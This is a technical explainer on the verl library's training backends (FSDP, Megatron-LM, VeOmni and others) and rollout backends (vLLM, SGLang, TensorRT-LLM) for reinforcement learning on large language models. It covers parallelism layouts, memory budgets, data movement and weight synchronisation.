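# Training and rollout backends in verl: FSDP, Megatron-LM, vLLM and SGLang

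## Why verl uses two engines, and how Ray connects them

verl (earlier written veRL) is an open-source library for reinforcement learning on large language models. It began at ByteDance as the public implementation of *HybridFlow* (2024), by Sheng, Wu and colleagues at the company and the University of Hong Kong. In January 2026 the project moved to an account of its own, and by November verl had reached version 0.9.1. The library leaves the heavy computation to other software. One engine trains the model, a different engine generates text from it, and verl supplies the program that coordinates the two and moves data between them. The word "backend" covers any engine that verl can drive in either role.

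### One step of reinforcement learning

The model being trained is called the actor, or policy. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for learning from human feedback, each step starts with the rollout, in which the actor generates responses to a batch of prompts. Three other models then score the responses, each in one forward pass. A reward model grades each response, a critic estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text, and a frozen reference policy computes the probability it would have given each token, so that training can penalise the actor for drifting too far from the reference policy. Forward and backward passes through the actor and the critic then update their weights.

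GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the critic. The actor generates several responses to each prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline for each one. For mathematics and code, a function that checks the answer or runs the tests can replace the reward model.

Generation and training place different demands on a GPU. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token requires reading all the model's weights from GPU memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, that is 14 GB. On an NVIDIA A100, the GPU used in the HybridFlow experiments, reading the weights takes about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond. When the GPU generates many responses together, each read of the weights produces a token for every response. But each response has its own KV cache (the attention keys and values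 of all its earlier tokens), which the GPU has to hold and reread, so memory traffic still sets the speed of generation.

Training works on text that is already complete, so it can process thousands of tokens through a layer at once. This keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, and their speed becomes the limit. Training also needs far more memory. With the number formats that Sheng and colleagues used, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB for weights, 28 GB for gradients and at least 56 GB for the optimizer's running averages. The total is at least 98 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 holds.

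The best way to split the model therefore also differs between training and generation. Sheng and colleagues give the example of eight GPUs that train a 7-billion-parameter model in eight parts but generate faster with four copies of it, each in two parts. They tested this on 16 GPUs, splitting the model into eight parts for training and one to eight parts for generation. Compared with keeping eight parts, generation took 60.3% less time for a 7-billion-parameter model in two parts, and 36.4% less for a 13-billion-parameter model in four. Using even fewer parts brought no further gain, which they attribute to the larger KV cache on each GPU. The exact percentages are dated (the test used vLLM 0.3.1 and forced every response to 1,024 tokens), but the direction of the effect follows from the hardware. Using different splits requires resharding, which means rearranging the weights each time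 the actor passes from training to generation.

### The engines and the ways to split a model

FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) is PyTorch's built-in tool for training models that do not fit on one GPU. verl's developers recommend FSDP2, a rewrite of FSDP, for better throughput and memory use.

Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's library for training very large models, and it can split a model along several dimensions at once. According to verl's *Megatron-LM Backend*, the drawback is that its checkpoints must be converted to and from the Hugging Face format, in which most open models are distributed.

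vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is an open-source engine for serving a language model to many users at once. It stores the KV cache in small pages, much as an operating system manages memory, so that little space goes to waste.

SGLang is another open-source serving engine, and it reuses the KV cache of any text that several requests share. This helps in long conversations, where each request repeats the earlier turns, and in GRPO, where a group of responses starts from one prompt.

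The ways of splitting the work are easiest to see with eight GPUs and one batch of text:

- Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on every GPU. Each works through an eighth of the batch, and they average their gradients before the update.
- Fully sharded data parallelism also gives each GPU an eighth of the batch, but each stores only an eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. It borrows the remaining weights one layer at a time.
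- Tensor parallelism cuts the weight matrices into eight strips. All eight GPUs work on the same tokens and combine their partial results within every layer, so they need very fast links.
- Pipeline parallelism turns a 32-layer model into eight stages of four layers. Each GPU hands its output to the next, and small batches follow one another to keep the later stages busy.
- Context parallelism cuts the text. Each GPU takes an eighth of a long sequence, and the GPUs exchange keys and values so that tokens can still attend to earlier ones.
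- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. With 64 experts, each GPU holds eight, and tokens travel to the GPU that has their expert and back.

Large runs combine several of these. Sheng and colleagues write a layout as the number of pipeline stages, tensor shards and data-parallel copies, in that order. Multiplying the three gives the number of GPUs. The eight-GPU example above uses 1-8-1 for training and 1-2-4 for generation.

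### One controller, many workers

Older reinforcement learning frameworks such as RLlib used a single controller, which is one process that manages the whole job and sends work to every device. This makes the program easy to read and change. But a large language model can involve billions of operations, and dispatching them all from one process is slow.

Systems built for language models, such as DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF, used a multi-controller design. Every GPU runs its own copy of the same program, and the copies coordinate directly, as in ordinary PyTorch training. This is fast but awkward with four models, because the actor's code must send data to the critic at exactly the point where the critic's code receives it. Changing the algorithm therefore means editing several models' code.

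HybridFlow uses both. Sheng and colleagues noticed that the graph connecting the models has only a few nodes, however large each node is. A single controller can handle that graph cheaply, while each model runs inside its node as an ordinary distributed program. The algorithm then becomes a short script. For GRPO it looks roughly like this:

```
for prompts in loader:
    data = actor.generate_sequences(prompts)   # rollout engine
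    data = ref.compute_log_prob(data)          # forward pass only
    data = reward.compute_reward(data)
    data = add_advantages(data)                # on the controller
    actor.update_actor(data)                   # training engine
```

Sheng and colleagues needed eight lines for PPO and five more for Safe-RLHF, a variant with an additional model that scores safety. Easier debugging was also a motive. In *The Design of verl.single_controller*, Zhang traces the module to a request to make a toy single-process script distributed with as few changes as possible, while still letting people inspect intermediate tensors. In verl's HybridFlow programming guide, the developers acknowledge the drawback that data has to travel back and forth whenever the controller and the workers interact.

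verl makes these calls through Ray, an open-source framework for distributed Python. Ray can start an object in a process on another machine and let a program call the object's methods over the network. By default, each call reaches only one process, but `update_actor` has to reach all of them.

verl bridges that gap with resource pools and worker groups. A resource pool is a set of GPUs. A worker group is the set of processes, usually one per GPU, that serve one role such as actor or critic. The trainer creates both at start-up, as verl's *Trainer Interface* documents. Models that share a pool are colocated and take turns on the same GPUs, while models in separate pools can run at the same time. The code in *verl Tutorial* shows the worker group giving each process two environment variables, `RANK` and `WORLD_SIZE`, in effect "number 3 of 8". PyTorch's distributed programs look for these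 variables anyway, so FSDP or Megatron-LM can run much as if a user had launched it in the usual way.

In the worker's code, the `register` decorator marks `update_actor` with a dispatch mode, a rule for dividing the input and joining the output. The worker group reads these marks at start-up and creates its own method with the same name. When the controller calls that method, a dispatch function divides the batch and an execute function sends one remote call to each worker. Every worker then runs the same update on its own piece. verl's *Engine Workers* describes how, in the current code, each worker loops over mini-batches and takes one optimizer step for each, so a single call from the controller can trigger many steps. The GPUs exchange gradients without involving the controller. A collect function then merges what the workers return, which for `update_actor` is little more than the loss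 and other metrics.

verl has to divide the batch according to the layout. Under 1-2-4, both GPUs of a tensor-parallel pair must receive the same tokens, so verl splits the batch into four pieces, not eight. verl used to have special dispatch modes for Megatron-LM, but it now derives the split from the engine's actual layout. A call such as `init_model`, which loads the model, needs no split, so its mode (`ONE_TO_ALL`) copies the arguments to every worker.

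### Taking the data out of the controller

Sheng and colleagues wrote that the controller passes only placeholders for results, while the data moves from GPU to GPU with no central bottleneck. In practice, however, the library's collect functions merged the workers' output into one large batch in the controller process, and the next call divided it again. *DistFlow* (2025), which presents a rival framework, criticised verl for forcing all data through a single node. verl's developers agreed in the January 2026 release post for verl 0.7, calling the arrangement a major limitation.

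Plain-text batches are small. In a batch from the HybridFlow experiments, with 1,024 prompts and responses of 1,024 tokens each, every field that stores eight bytes per token takes about 17 MB. But 1,024 colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, stored as 32-bit numbers, take about 13 GB. Router replay can also add hundreds of numbers per token, because it records which experts processed each token during generation so that training can repeat the choices. The developers first tried Ray's built-in object store but found it slow, because it was not optimized for tensors and could not fetch individual columns.

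The solution is TransferQueue, a separate data store. verl's *TransferQueue Data System* describes a table with one row per training sample and one column per field, such as the tokens or the log-probabilities. Storage units on different machines hold the contents, in ordinary CPU memory by default. TransferQueue has its own small controller, which tracks which fields are ready and which tasks have already used them. verl's main controller now sends workers only instructions and a description of the rows. Each worker fetches only the columns it needs, so a task that needs only rewards doesn't fetch the images. The worker then writes its results as a new column and returns another description.

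Version 0.8.0 introduced a new synchronous trainer built on TransferQueue and deprecated the old trainer's launch script. The release notes report a speedup of up to 2x in multimodal training on 128 GPUs, without naming the model or the baseline. The TransferQueue documentation reports a gain of 49.1% for multimodal training on 128 NVIDIA H100s. These may well be the same measurement, since a run that takes 49.1% less time is 1.96 times as fast. If the 49.1% refers to throughput, the speedup is only about 1.5x. Both figures are for multimodal training, which moves the most data, so the gain should be smaller for text-only runs.

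*Universal and Efficient Loading Balancing for RL Training of Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes FlexRL, a system that also leaves only metadata on the controller. The paper reports speedups of 4.2 to 7.7 times on 128 GPUs, but FlexRL also balances long sequences across GPUs, so it is unknown how much of the speedup comes from the data path. NVIDIA uses TransferQueue itself in a beta feature of its NeMo RL library, described in *Train with Single-Controller (Async GRPO and PPO)*.

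### Choosing a pair of engines

A typical run combines one rollout engine with one training engine. According to verl's *Installation* guide, as of December 4, 2026, the rollout engine can be vLLM or SGLang, but not both. The training engine can be FSDP (the default), Megatron-LM or VeOmni, a ByteDance library that builds on FSDP. The user names the pair when launching a job, for example with `--extra vllm --extra fsdp`, and the package manager uv rejects incompatible combinations. The two rollout engines need different versions of Hugging Face's transformers library (5.5.3 for vLLM and 5.3.0 for SGLang), and the training engine uses the same version as the chosen rollout engine.

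The developers recommend FSDP or FSDP2 for research and prototypes, and Megatron-LM for better scalability. vLLM releases before 0.18.0 no longer work. The guide's text lists Megatron-LM 0.13.1 as the supported version, but the automatic installation builds 0.19.2. AMD GPUs, Huawei's Ascend processors and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM rollout engine are not covered by this installation route and have their own Docker images. Switching an example script from vLLM to SGLang on NVIDIA hardware only requires setting `INFER_BACKEND=sglang`.

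## The training engines: FSDP, Megatron-LM and a common interface

FSDP and Megatron-LM both spread a model over many GPUs, and most of the practical differences between them come from what they send between those GPUs. FSDP brings the weights to each GPU when that GPU needs them, while Megatron-LM mostly leaves the weights in place and sends intermediate results from GPU to GPU.

### What each GPU holds and sends

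Under FSDP, the GPUs exchange their shards of a layer just before computing it, in an operation called an all-gather, and then discard the shards they received. They repeat the exchange in the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter then sums the gradients and gives each GPU the part for its own shard. Each GPU then updates that shard.

For a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers on eight GPUs, each GPU receives about 12 GB in the forward pass and another 12 GB in the backward pass. This amount doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the batch, so FSDP works best when each GPU processes many tokens per exchange. FSDP2 follows the same scheme but shards each weight matrix separately, whereas the original FSDP flattened a layer's weights into one long array. verl's developers say FSDP2 can also offload to CPU memory even while gradients accumulate over several small batches.

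For long texts, verl combines FSDP with Ulysses, a form of sequence parallelism from the DeepSpeed project. Ulysses splits the tokens of a sequence across GPUs, which exchange data before and after each attention layer so that each GPU handles all the tokens for a few attention heads.

In Megatron-LM, each GPU holds a fixed piece of the model, such as one strip of every matrix in five of the layers. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass, exchanging a vector of a few thousand numbers per token. Pipeline stages pass one such vector per token to the next stage. This traffic grows with the number of tokens and hardly depends on how many parameters each layer has. Any data-parallel copies of the model still have to average their gradients, and Megatron-LM's distributed optimizer divides the optimizer state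 among the copies so that none of it is stored twice.

The user has to choose the parallelism layout. In a guide to training the MoE model Qwen3-235B, verl (2025) recommends raising tensor parallelism first, adding pipeline stages when necessary, and using context parallelism for longer sequences.

In the January 2026 release post, verl's developers rated the three training engines they then supported, without publishing measurements:

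| Engine | Ways to split the work | Performance | Models | Time to support a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP | FSDP, sequence | Medium for dense models, low for MoE | All transformers | Day 0 |
| Megatron-LM | Data, tensor, pipeline, expert, context | High | Those that Megatron-Bridge supports | A few weeks or months |
| VeOmni | FSDP, sequence, expert | Medium | Those on VeOmni's own list | About a week |

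The low rating for MoE models comes without an explanation, but a likely reason is that FSDP has to gather all of a model's parameters, including the experts a token doesn't use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so each byte FSDP moves supports about 18 times less computation than it would in a dense model of the same size. A single gathered layer also takes up about 22 GB, more than a quarter of the memory on an 80 GB GPU. Expert parallelism avoids most of this by keeping the experts in place and sending the tokens to them.

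### Loading a model from Hugging Face

FSDP can support a new model on the day of its release because it runs Hugging Face's own code for the model and loads the published weights directly. But verl patches that code at runtime, for example to make attention work with Ulysses. Zhang (2025), in *Model Engine*, warns that a new version of the transformers library can easily break these patches.

Megatron-LM has its own model code, a single `GPTModel` class that covers every supported architecture. Hugging Face usually stores the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer as three tensors, while Megatron-LM stores them as one, interleaved. A converter has to merge and rename tensors, split them for tensor parallelism and send each expert to the right GPU, then reverse these steps when it exports the weights.

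In mid-2025, training DeepSeek-V3 in verl started from a copy of the model that a contributor had already converted to Megatron-LM's checkpoint format. verl later used mbridge, a library that converts the weights as it loads them, and version 0.7 integrated NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge for the same purpose. According to verl's Qwen3-235B guide, Megatron-Bridge now both builds the model and converts the weights, but the optimizer state always stays in Megatron-LM's distributed format. Users rarely have to convert anything themselves, but someone still has to write the mapping for each new architecture, and Megatron-LM has to support its layers, which accounts for the weeks or months listed in the table.

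### One interface for every engine

verl originally had separate worker code for each engine, in `fsdp_workers.py` and `megatron_workers.py`. Each file defined its own actor and critic workers, with separate PPO code behind them, so a change to the algorithm could mean writing the same thing twice.

In October 2025, verl (2025) introduced a replacement, the model engine, in version 0.6.0. It was a prototype that covered FSDP and Megatron-LM, and only the supervised fine-tuning trainer used it. The notes for verl's *v0.7 release* (2026), from January, describe both engines as production-ready. At that point, verl planned to deprecate the old workers in 0.8 and remove them in 0.9. The notes for 0.8.0 list the deprecation as a breaking change, but verl's engine documentation from April 2026, before that release, already describes the old modules and the setting that switched back to them as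 removed. Code that imports the old workers is therefore likely to fail after an upgrade to 0.8.0.

The new design rests on an abstract class, `BaseEngine`, which each training engine implements. Its main methods are:

- `initialize` loads the model and creates the optimizer and the learning-rate scheduler.
- `forward_backward_batch` takes a batch and a loss function, runs the forward pass and, unless told otherwise, the backward pass.
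- `optimizer_zero_grad`, `optimizer_step` and `lr_scheduler_step` carry out the parts of an update.
- `to` moves the weights, gradients or optimizer state between GPU and CPU memory.
- `get_per_tensor_param` yields the weights one tensor at a time for the rollout engine.

One update of the actor then looks roughly like this for every engine:

```
for mini_batch in mini_batches:
    engine.optimizer_zero_grad()
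    engine.forward_backward_batch(mini_batch, ppo_loss)
    engine.optimizer_step()
```

The interface puts the forward and backward passes in one method because of pipeline parallelism. FSDP can run both passes on one micro-batch before starting the next, but a pipeline has to overlap the forward passes of some micro-batches with the backward passes of others, and only its last stage has the outputs that the loss function needs. If the two passes were separate calls, the caller would have to manage that schedule. With a combined method, the caller passes in the loss function and the engine applies it at the right point in the schedule.

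`TrainingWorker` wraps one engine and makes it available to the controller through Ray. Its `train_mini_batch` method runs the loop above, and `infer_batch` runs only the forward pass, which is enough to compute log-probabilities. verl uses the same class for the actor, the critic, the reference policy and supervised fine-tuning. A larger class, `ActorRolloutRefWorker`, colocates an actor, a rollout engine and optionally a reference policy. Since version 0.7.1, however, vLLM has run the model in a separate process from training. The developers modelled the methods of `TrainingWorker` on Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service. In August 2026 they released VeRL-Tinker, which lets people use their own GPUs to run training loops written for Tinker.

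`EngineRegistry` chooses the engine class based on the model type, engine name and device. For example, `(language_model, fsdp2, cuda)` selects `FSDPEngineWithLMHead`. Changing `language_model` to `value_model` selects a critic version, which outputs one value per token instead of a score for every word in the vocabulary. When a Megatron-LM job runs on Ascend processors, the registry selects Huawei's MindSpeed classes. In April 2026 the registry listed critic engines only for FSDP and Megatron-LM, and version 0.8.0 added one for VeOmni. The lack of critics for other engines limits the choice for PPO but not for GRPO, which has no critic.

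To add an engine, a developer writes a subclass of `BaseEngine` and registers it, without changing the trainer. Zhang also describes a test that runs supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with various engines and layouts. It checks that the loss and the size of the gradient after the first step are close across these runs. This should catch a badly converted matrix or a wrongly divided batch, but not small differences that build up over hundreds of steps.

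The rewrite also changed the data format. The old trainer padded every sequence in a batch to the same length. For three responses of 500 tokens and one of 8,000, it stored 32,000 positions for 9,500 real tokens. Version 0.7 began sending nested tensors, which hold sequences of different lengths without padding.

### VeOmni, TorchTitan and Automodel

Three newer engines use the common interface and serve as intermediate options between FSDP and Megatron-LM. All three can place experts on different GPUs, which the basic FSDP engine cannot do.

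VeOmni adds expert parallelism to FSDP and Ulysses. It was still in alpha when version 0.7 came out. Version 0.8.0 added router replay for MoE models and example scripts for Qwen models of up to 122 billion parameters. The *Performance Reference* of VeRL-Omni, a sister project for image and multimodal models, compares VeOmni with the original FSDP on 64 H100s. Training Qwen-Image, an image generator, took 100 seconds per step with VeOmni and 105 with FSDP. The test left out sequence parallelism and is weak evidence of how well VeOmni handles large MoE language models, which is its main attraction.

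TorchTitan is the PyTorch team's library for large-scale training. verl's *TorchTitan Backend* (2026) describes an engine that combines FSDP2 with tensor, context and expert parallelism. verl (2026) also listed pipeline parallelism in the notes for version 0.7.1, but according to the October documentation, the engine doesn't support it yet. The configuration accepts a pipeline size, but the forward step then raises an error.

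Automodel is part of NVIDIA's NeMo family. According to verl's *Automodel Backend* (2026), it offers FSDP2, tensor parallelism and expert parallelism, and works with any Hugging Face model. For MoE models it uses DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for sending tokens to experts and back. The TorchTitan and Automodel engines leave model building, parallelism, the optimizer and checkpoints to the outside library, while verl keeps its own training loop and loss functions.

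### Fitting DeepSeek-V3 into 96 GPUs

DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example of a model that needs Megatron-LM in verl, and the main difficulty in training it is memory. Training commonly uses 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the BF16 (16-bit) weight, 4 for its FP32 (32-bit) gradient, 4 for an FP32 master copy of the weight, and 8 for the Adam optimizer's two running averages. (The 14 bytes per parameter in the HybridFlow figures leave out the master copy.) For 671 billion parameters, this comes to 12.1 TB. Ninety-six 80 GB GPUs have only 7.7 TB in total, and some of that is needed for activations.

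The first version of verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* (2025), published in June, avoided the problem by using 512 H20s with 96 GB each. The H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, has plenty of memory but much less computing power than the H100. By August, the revised guide had lowered the minimum to 96 H20s for DeepSeek 671b and from 128 to 32 for Qwen3-235B.

Most of the saving comes from the optimizer. The master weights and Adam averages take up 12 of the 18 bytes, or 8.1 TB. The `OFFLOAD_FRACTION` setting determines how much of the optimizer's work and data moves to the CPU. When it is 1, only weights and gradients remain on the GPUs, about 42 GB each on 96 GPUs. On 128 GPUs the guide recommends 0.5, which leaves about 63 GB on each. On 256 GPUs the full 18 bytes come to 47 GB per GPU, and the recommended fraction is 0.

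The guide's layout for 96 GPUs has 12 pipeline stages of eight GPUs each. DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers don't divide evenly by 12, so 11 stages take five layers each and the last takes six. Within a stage, the eight GPUs split the attention matrices by tensor parallelism, and each GPU holds 32 of the 256 routed experts in each of the stage's MoE layers. The 96 GPUs together hold only one copy of the model.

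With this layout, one step took 1,700 seconds, including 1,050 for the rollout, and responses averaged 1,960 tokens. GPU memory use was 66 GB. According to the guide, the setup needs 1.6 TB of CPU memory in each eight-GPU machine, more than twice the 671 GB that the optimizer data alone would take. The reference policy, gradients being moved to the CPU and temporary buffers probably account for much of the rest. Version 0.8.0 fixed a problem that doubled peak CPU memory while the Megatron-LM engine moved the model off the GPUs.

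The guide reports a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 0.19, meaning that the GPUs did useful arithmetic at 19% of their peak rate. A verl conference talk in September 2025 gave different figures, with 96 H100s and an MFU of about 0.12. Despite the lower MFU, the talk's figure works out at more useful operations per second per GPU, about 119 trillion compared with about 28 trillion for the guide's H20s. This is because an H100's peak is 989 trillion BF16 operations per second and an H20's is 148 trillion.

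MFU also tends to fall as a job uses more GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller MoE model, the August guide lists 0.40 on eight GPUs, 0.37 on 16 and 0.31 on 32, so quadrupling the number of GPUs increased throughput about 3.1 times.

verl's Megatron-LM support has moved on since that run. The 2025 guide switched off multi-token prediction, an extra part of DeepSeek-V3 that predicts more than one token ahead, and version 0.7.1 made it trainable. Version 0.7 added experimental training in 8-bit numbers, and 0.8.0 added dynamic context parallelism. verl's automatic installation now pairs Megatron-LM 0.19.2 with Megatron-Bridge 0.6.2 and DeepEP 1.2.1, where the August 2025 image used a preview of Megatron-LM 0.13.0. The highlights of 0.7.1 and 0.8.0 don't include a new speed for the 671B run, so its gain from these changes is unknown.

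verl's *Megatron Lite backend* (2026) describes an experimental engine for DeepSeek-V4. Its launch scripts use 128 GPUs by default. Megatron Lite is a smaller code path inside NVIDIA's Megatron-LM project, meant for quick changes. In deterministic runs with the distributed optimizer, it produced exactly the same losses and gradient norms as the standard Megatron-LM code and ran at a similar speed.

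### How much faster is Megatron-LM?

The developers' advice to prototype with FSDP seems reasonable because FSDP runs almost any new model without conversion. Whether to switch to Megatron-LM for scale depends on what "scale" means.

The 2026 Tevatron study compared the two engines on rerankers (models that reorder search results), not on verl jobs. Megatron-LM was 22% faster when each engine ran with its recommended settings, but only about 4% faster when both used the same topology. Most of its advantage there came from the topology rather than faster code.

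The difference in training speed matters even less in reinforcement learning, because the choice of training engine has little effect on the time spent generating text. In the 671B run, everything except the rollout took 650 seconds. A 22% gain in speed across all of that work would save about 117 seconds, or 7% of the step. A 4% gain would save 25 seconds, or 1.5%. Both are upper estimates, since the 650 seconds presumably include some work besides training.

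Speed alone is a weak reason to take on Megatron-LM's conversion and layout settings for a dense model that FSDP handles comfortably. The case is much stronger for a large MoE model, where FSDP would have to gather hundreds of billions of parameters for every micro-batch. Megatron-LM is no longer the only option for such models, though, because VeOmni, TorchTitan and Automodel also support expert parallelism. Version 0.8.0 also includes a Megatron-FSDP mode, which brings FSDP-style sharding to the Megatron-LM engine.

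## The rollout engines, and how new weights reach them

Whichever engine trains the actor, the new weights have to reach the rollout engine. The HybridFlow paper solved this for the case where training and generation take turns on the same GPUs, inside the same processes. verl now uses more general methods because its rollout engines run as separate servers, often on their own GPUs.

### The 3D-HybridEngine

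Sheng and colleagues named their resharding component the 3D-HybridEngine. Suppose training splits the model into $p$ pipeline stages and $t$ tensor shards, while generation uses $p_g$ stages and $t_g$ shards. Because generation usually runs faster with fewer parts, the GPUs that hold one copy of the model in training can hold several in generation. The number of generation copies per training copy is

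$$d_g = \frac{pt}{p_g t_g}$$

Which GPUs form a copy of the model affects how much data they exchange. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the model for training, and generation uses two copies, each split in half across two GPUs. The usual numbering would put one copy on GPUs 1 and 2 and the other on GPUs 3 and 4. GPU 2 would then need the second half of the model, but it holds the second quarter, which belongs to the first half. It would have to fetch that entire half and use extra memory to keep its own quarter for the next training step.

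Sheng and colleagues instead put one copy of the model on GPUs 1 and 3 and the other on GPUs 2 and 4. GPUs 1 and 2 both need the first half of the model, and each already holds one of the two quarters in that half, so they only have to send each other the quarter they hold. Every GPU reuses the weights it has, and none stores anything twice.

For the 7-billion-parameter model in the paper's 16-GPU test, with the layout 1-8-2 for training and two tensor shards for generation, $d_g$ is 4. The weights take up 14 GB, so each GPU starts with 1.75 GB, needs 7 GB, and receives the other 5.25 GB from three neighbours. With $M$ for the size of the whole model, the paper's formulas give:

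| Method | Data each GPU receives | Here | Peak memory for weights | Here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | $\frac{tpd-1}{tpd}M$ | 13.1 GB | $M$ | 14 GB |
| HybridFlow, usual grouping | $\frac{tp-1}{tp}M$ | 12.25 GB | $M$ | 14 GB |
| HybridFlow, new grouping | $\frac{tp-t_gp_g}{t_gp_gtp}M$ | 5.25 GB | $\frac{1}{t_gp_g}M$ | 7 GB |

Sheng and colleagues found that HybridFlow shortened the time between training and generation by an average of 55.2%, or 11.7 seconds, and by up to 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds, with 70-billion-parameter models. Across their experiments, its throughput was 1.53 to 20.57 times that of DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner, the main alternatives in 2024.

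The top of that range comes from the comparison with NeMo-Aligner, which had no KV cache in its generation engine and spent up to 81.2% of each iteration on generation. On PPO, HybridFlow was on average 12.52 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner, but 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF.

The tests used Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on up to 128 A100s, with every prompt and every response 1,024 tokens long. Sheng and colleagues fixed the length because the baselines might lack continuous batching, which starts a new response as each one finishes. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed today's main source of waste, GPUs sitting idle while long responses finish. The experiments also included no MoE models and no conversations with tools, so the speedups are a poor guide to how verl compares with other systems today.

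### From batches to servers

In verl's original SPMD mode (single program, multiple data), each training process also contained part of the rollout engine. The controller sent in a batch of prompts and waited for all the responses. To make vLLM work in this mode, Sheng and colleagues had to replace its central KV-cache manager with a distributed one.

Batch calls work well enough when each prompt gets one answer. But an agent may write code, wait for it to run, read the output and continue, perhaps a dozen times. If the engine handles the batch turn by turn, every conversation waits for the slowest tool call. A server takes each request separately and adds it to whatever it is already generating, so one conversation can be on its ninth turn while another is on its second.

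verl offered server-based rollout in beta from July 2025, and version 0.6.0 began the general move that October. SGLang went first. According to the verl notes for that release, the developers took SGLang out of the trainer process and then switched it to its native server mode. vLLM's model runner stayed inside the trainer for another few months. Version 0.7 removed SPMD rollout altogether, and verl gave fewer intrusive changes to the engines as one of the reasons.

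`AgentLoop` is the client side of this arrangement, and its main method, `run`, handles a single sample from start to finish. `SingleTurnAgentLoop` sends a prompt and returns the response. `ToolAgentLoop` sends the conversation so far, looks for a tool call in the reply, runs the tool, appends the result and sends everything again. Users can write their own loops, for example for an agent that edits a code repository.

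The servers take and return token ids instead of text. *verl Flexible and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Library for LLM Reasoning* (Guo, 2025) says this avoids ambiguity. The same string can often be split into tokens in several ways, so if the server returned text and the trainer tokenized it again, the trainer might compute probabilities for tokens that the actor never chose.

### vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

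vLLM has been part of verl since the HybridFlow paper. SGLang arrived as a preview in version 0.3.0, in March 2025, when verl supported it only on a single machine and only with FSDP. Within seven months it had become the first engine to run as a proper server, and the two have stayed close since then. Router replay, for instance, came to vLLM as an experiment in version 0.7 and to SGLang in 0.7.1.

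Version 0.8.0, from June 2026, supports vLLM 0.20.2 and SGLang 0.5.12, and its new features differ more between the engines. For SGLang, verl added prefill–decode disaggregation, which uses separate GPUs for prefill, which processes the prompt, and decoding, which generates the response token by token. This keeps a long new prompt from delaying responses already in progress. It should help most with agents, whose prompts grow at every turn, but the release highlights don't include measurements.

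The same release added a Mooncake connector for vLLM, which can store the KV cache outside the engine. verl has to clear that store after each weight update, because keys and values computed with the old weights no longer match the model. This limits how much an engine can gain from caching across training steps, a problem that doesn't arise when serving a fixed model.

TensorRT-LLM became the third option in version 0.7.1. Version 0.8.0 let it generate across several machines and take part in asynchronous training.

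Documentation for the newer training modes tends to mention vLLM first. The May 2026 guide to fully asynchronous training lists only vLLM as supported, but version 0.8.0 includes a fix for SGLang in that mode, so the guide was probably out of date. For ordinary runs, required features and model support seem like better reasons to choose an engine than general claims about speed.

### One weight update on shared GPUs

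After the training engine finishes its optimizer steps, the controller calls `update_weights` on every worker. In the colocated case, the update then goes roughly like this:

1. The training engine exports its weights one tensor at a time, through the method that all verl's training engines share. FSDP has to assemble each tensor from its shards, and Megatron-LM also has to convert it to the Hugging Face layout.
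2. The worker places the tensors in a buffer in GPU memory.
3. Through CUDA IPC (inter-process communication), the rollout process opens that same GPU memory. The two processes coordinate over ZeroMQ, a messaging library, but the weights themselves never leave the GPU.
4. The rollout engine copies the parts it needs into its own weights, and the worker refills the buffer with the next tensors.
5. Once all the tensors have arrived, the rollout engine starts generating with an empty KV cache.

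verl adopted this method for vLLM in January 2026, when it moved the engine into its own processes. While training runs, the rollout engine can release its KV cache and move its weights off the GPU, which leaves the memory for gradients and optimizer state.

The new method gives up some of the 3D-HybridEngine's savings in communication and memory. If FSDP shards the 7-billion-parameter model over all 16 GPUs, each GPU receives about 13.1 GB in total to assemble every tensor, as with DeepSpeed-Chat, instead of 5.25 GB. The two engines also keep separate copies of the weights. The transfer itself doesn't require space for another complete model on the GPU, however, because the buffer holds only a few tensors at a time. The new method also allows any training engine to send weights to any rollout engine, regardless of how each splits the model.

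### Sending weights to other GPUs

CUDA IPC works only within one machine. When training and rollout use separate GPUs, verl sends the weights through its checkpoint engine, which, despite its name, has little to do with saving checkpoints to disk. The trainer passes the same stream of named tensors to `send_weights`, and the rollout side reads them from `receive_weights`. The first two transports were NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, which broadcasts the weights to all receivers, and NIXL, which sends them point to point.

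The checkpoint engine packs tensors into large buckets and can prepare one bucket while another is in transit. Since version 0.8.0 it also splits very large tensors into chunks. The buffers use a significant amount of memory. A verl pull request for AMD GPUs mentions 4 GB for NCCL alone, and keeps the buffers allocated between updates because repeatedly freeing them led to memory errors.

verl's *Recipe* for the fully asynchronous trainer reports how long one update took on H20s, with Megatron-LM as the training engine. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 16 GPUs on each side, the checkpoint engine cut the time from 15.76 to 4.38 seconds. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 64 on each side, it went from 58.57 to 23.70 seconds. The guide also lists 0.02 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on four plus four GPUs. That figure looks too low for a complete transfer, because each receiver would have to take in about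 700 GB per second, and an H20's NVLink carries 450 GB per second in each direction.

LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) criticises verl and two other frameworks, miles and slime, for broadcasting new weights from a single GPU. That GPU's network connection limits the speed of the whole transfer, and the trainers and rollout engines are idle during it. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, proposes direct transfers between many pairs of GPUs.

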